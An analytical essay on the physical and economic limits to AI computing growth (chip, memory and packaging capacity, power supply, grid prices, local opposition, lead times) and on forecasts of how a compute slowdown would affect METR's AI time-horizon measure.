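The first years of growth relied on existing capacity in the chip industry. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to AI chips. Once companies have used up that capacity, they have to build more.

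Higher memory prices have shifted supply toward AI chips faster than they have increased the total. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory in AI chips, which takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory. When prices rose sharply in late 2025, the companies could switch production from ordinary to fast memory fairly quickly, but that left less for phones and computers. Building new factories takes much longer. Micron broke ground on one in Idaho in 2022 and, as of late 2025, expected the first wafers in mid-2027.

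Packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, responded faster. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman said that packaging, not chips, was limiting supply and that the shortage would last about a year and a half. TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and set out to double it again in 2025. A company can add a packaging line in about a year because the line needs less advanced equipment than a chip factory.

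An advanced chip factory takes several years to build, as TSMC's first one in Arizona did. In the meantime, manufacturers can give AI chips a larger share of existing production. Epoch AI found that the chip designer Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, and that the combined computing power of these shipments doubled. Demand is also funding new factories. In January 2026 TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, about a third more than in 2025, though much of the resulting production will come years later.

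Electric power may be the hardest limit to raise. The AI Index reports that AI data centres used about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State, and that only 11.8 gigawatts of that went to the AI chips. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekânın gücü 7 ayda ikiye katlanıyor*, but an American power plant that started up in 2023 had typically applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier.

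Prices have risen much faster than the supply of power. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 American states from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power plants to be available when it needs them. The price in its auctions rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $333 for 2027–28, when a cap kept it from going higher. The last of those auctions still left PJM about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reserve target. Data-centre owners can avoid the wait for a connection by installing gas turbines on site, but by late 2025 turbine makers had orders stretching to 2028 and beyond. They are expanding their factories, but that also takes years.

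*The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, quotes a JP Morgan projection of 122 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity between 2026 and 2030. If all of it went to AI, the power available to AI would grow about 39% a year. Heffernan estimates that the energy efficiency of AI supercomputers improves by 34% a year. Together these would allow computing power to grow about 1.9-fold a year, well below the recent 2.6-fold. By the same rough calculation, keeping up the recent pace would take around 800 gigawatts by the end of 2030, far more electricity than the whole United States now uses on average. Companies may build more than JP Morgan projected, and chips may improve faster, but neither seems likely to make up the whole difference.

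Epoch AI gives a capital cost of $35 billion for a site with 1.1 gigawatts of power. At that price per gigawatt, 122 gigawatts would cost nearly $4 trillion.

Local opposition is a different kind of limit because money doesn't reliably overcome it. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues describe protests over pollution, water use and electricity bills. More building raises electricity demand and gives neighbours more to object to. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local pushback led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That three-year total is about a ninth of what the five big companies are projected to spend in 2026 alone, and developers can often move a project elsewhere, so opposition has probably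 delayed growth more than reduced it so far.

Delays also get longer as projects get larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see the results of each step before paying for the next. Each tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time. If one step takes two years, the next three and the one after that four, growth in computing power falls from 3.2-fold a year to 2.2-fold and then 1.8-fold. By this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster that would have been built by 2030 on the old trend arrives around 2035.

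### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, simulates the whole loop. It combines models of AI development based on computing power, the work AI can automate, and economic growth in which ideas get harder to find. Investment depends on conditions in the simulated economy, and expanding quickly costs more than expanding slowly. Economists call the extra expense adjustment costs, and Anthropic's $5 billion of short-notice computing power is a real example.

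In *GATE*, adjustment costs spread investment over more years even when everyone expects AI to be very profitable. The model's results depend on what users assume about how much computing power it takes to automate a given share of work, which nobody knows. *GATE* is a tool for comparing scenarios, so the events of 2026 can't confirm or refute it as they could a single forecast.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make a more testable prediction. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and that better algorithms come from experiment compute alone. Since both the horizon and computing power had grown at steady rates, they derive that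 one is proportional to the other:

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth of computing power

Growth here is on a logarithmic scale. The 0.454 is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and the 0.95 is the returns to research, r, with experiment compute as the only research input. The product is about 0.89, which gives these results:

| Growth of computing power per year | Growth of time horizon per year | Time for the horizon to double |
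|---|---|---|
| 3.7-fold | 3.2-fold | 7 months |
| 2.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| 1.9-fold | 1.8-fold | 15 months |
| 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 20 months |

The first row is roughly OpenAI's record, and the last is what happens if spending can grow only as fast as GDP.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending plans up to 2030, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI will reach a one-month horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay grows to seven years because the horizon is shorter to begin with, so more doublings remain when the slowdown starts.

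They tested one assumption on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. The horizon rose fairly steadily with compute, though less steeply among the largest models. If that flattening is real, delays are longer, and a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two. Two families are too few to tell, and they estimated Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks.

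The assumption that only experiment compute improves algorithms matters most, because it rules out a self-sustaining software loop from the start. If the model also includes human researchers, halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Including AI researchers who could replace experiments might change the result a great deal. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected a milder effect, with more investment in algorithms making up for part of a compute slowdown. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, however, extra effort on algorithms achieves nothing without more computing power.

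Progress up to 2026 was faster than the trend that both papers started from. METR's paper reported a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about two and a half hours by February 2026. Todd puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 14 hours. The old trend would not have reached that level until mid-2027.

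METR found that Anthropic's pace of improvement roughly doubled after October 2025 with no faster growth in its training compute, and the supply of chips was growing more slowly than in 2023. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which time horizons grow faster only if computing power does. It suggests that something else contributed, such as reasoning models or AI's help with research. The evidence isn't decisive, though, because companies may have increased their computing power for experiments and AI researchers faster than for training.

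The predicted delays are still untested because the forecast slowdown doesn't start until about 2028. It may start later than OpenAI's plans implied. Those plans were reported in a September 2025 article about a $350 billion computing bill, and just over a year later Anthropic's commitments alone were two and a half times as large.
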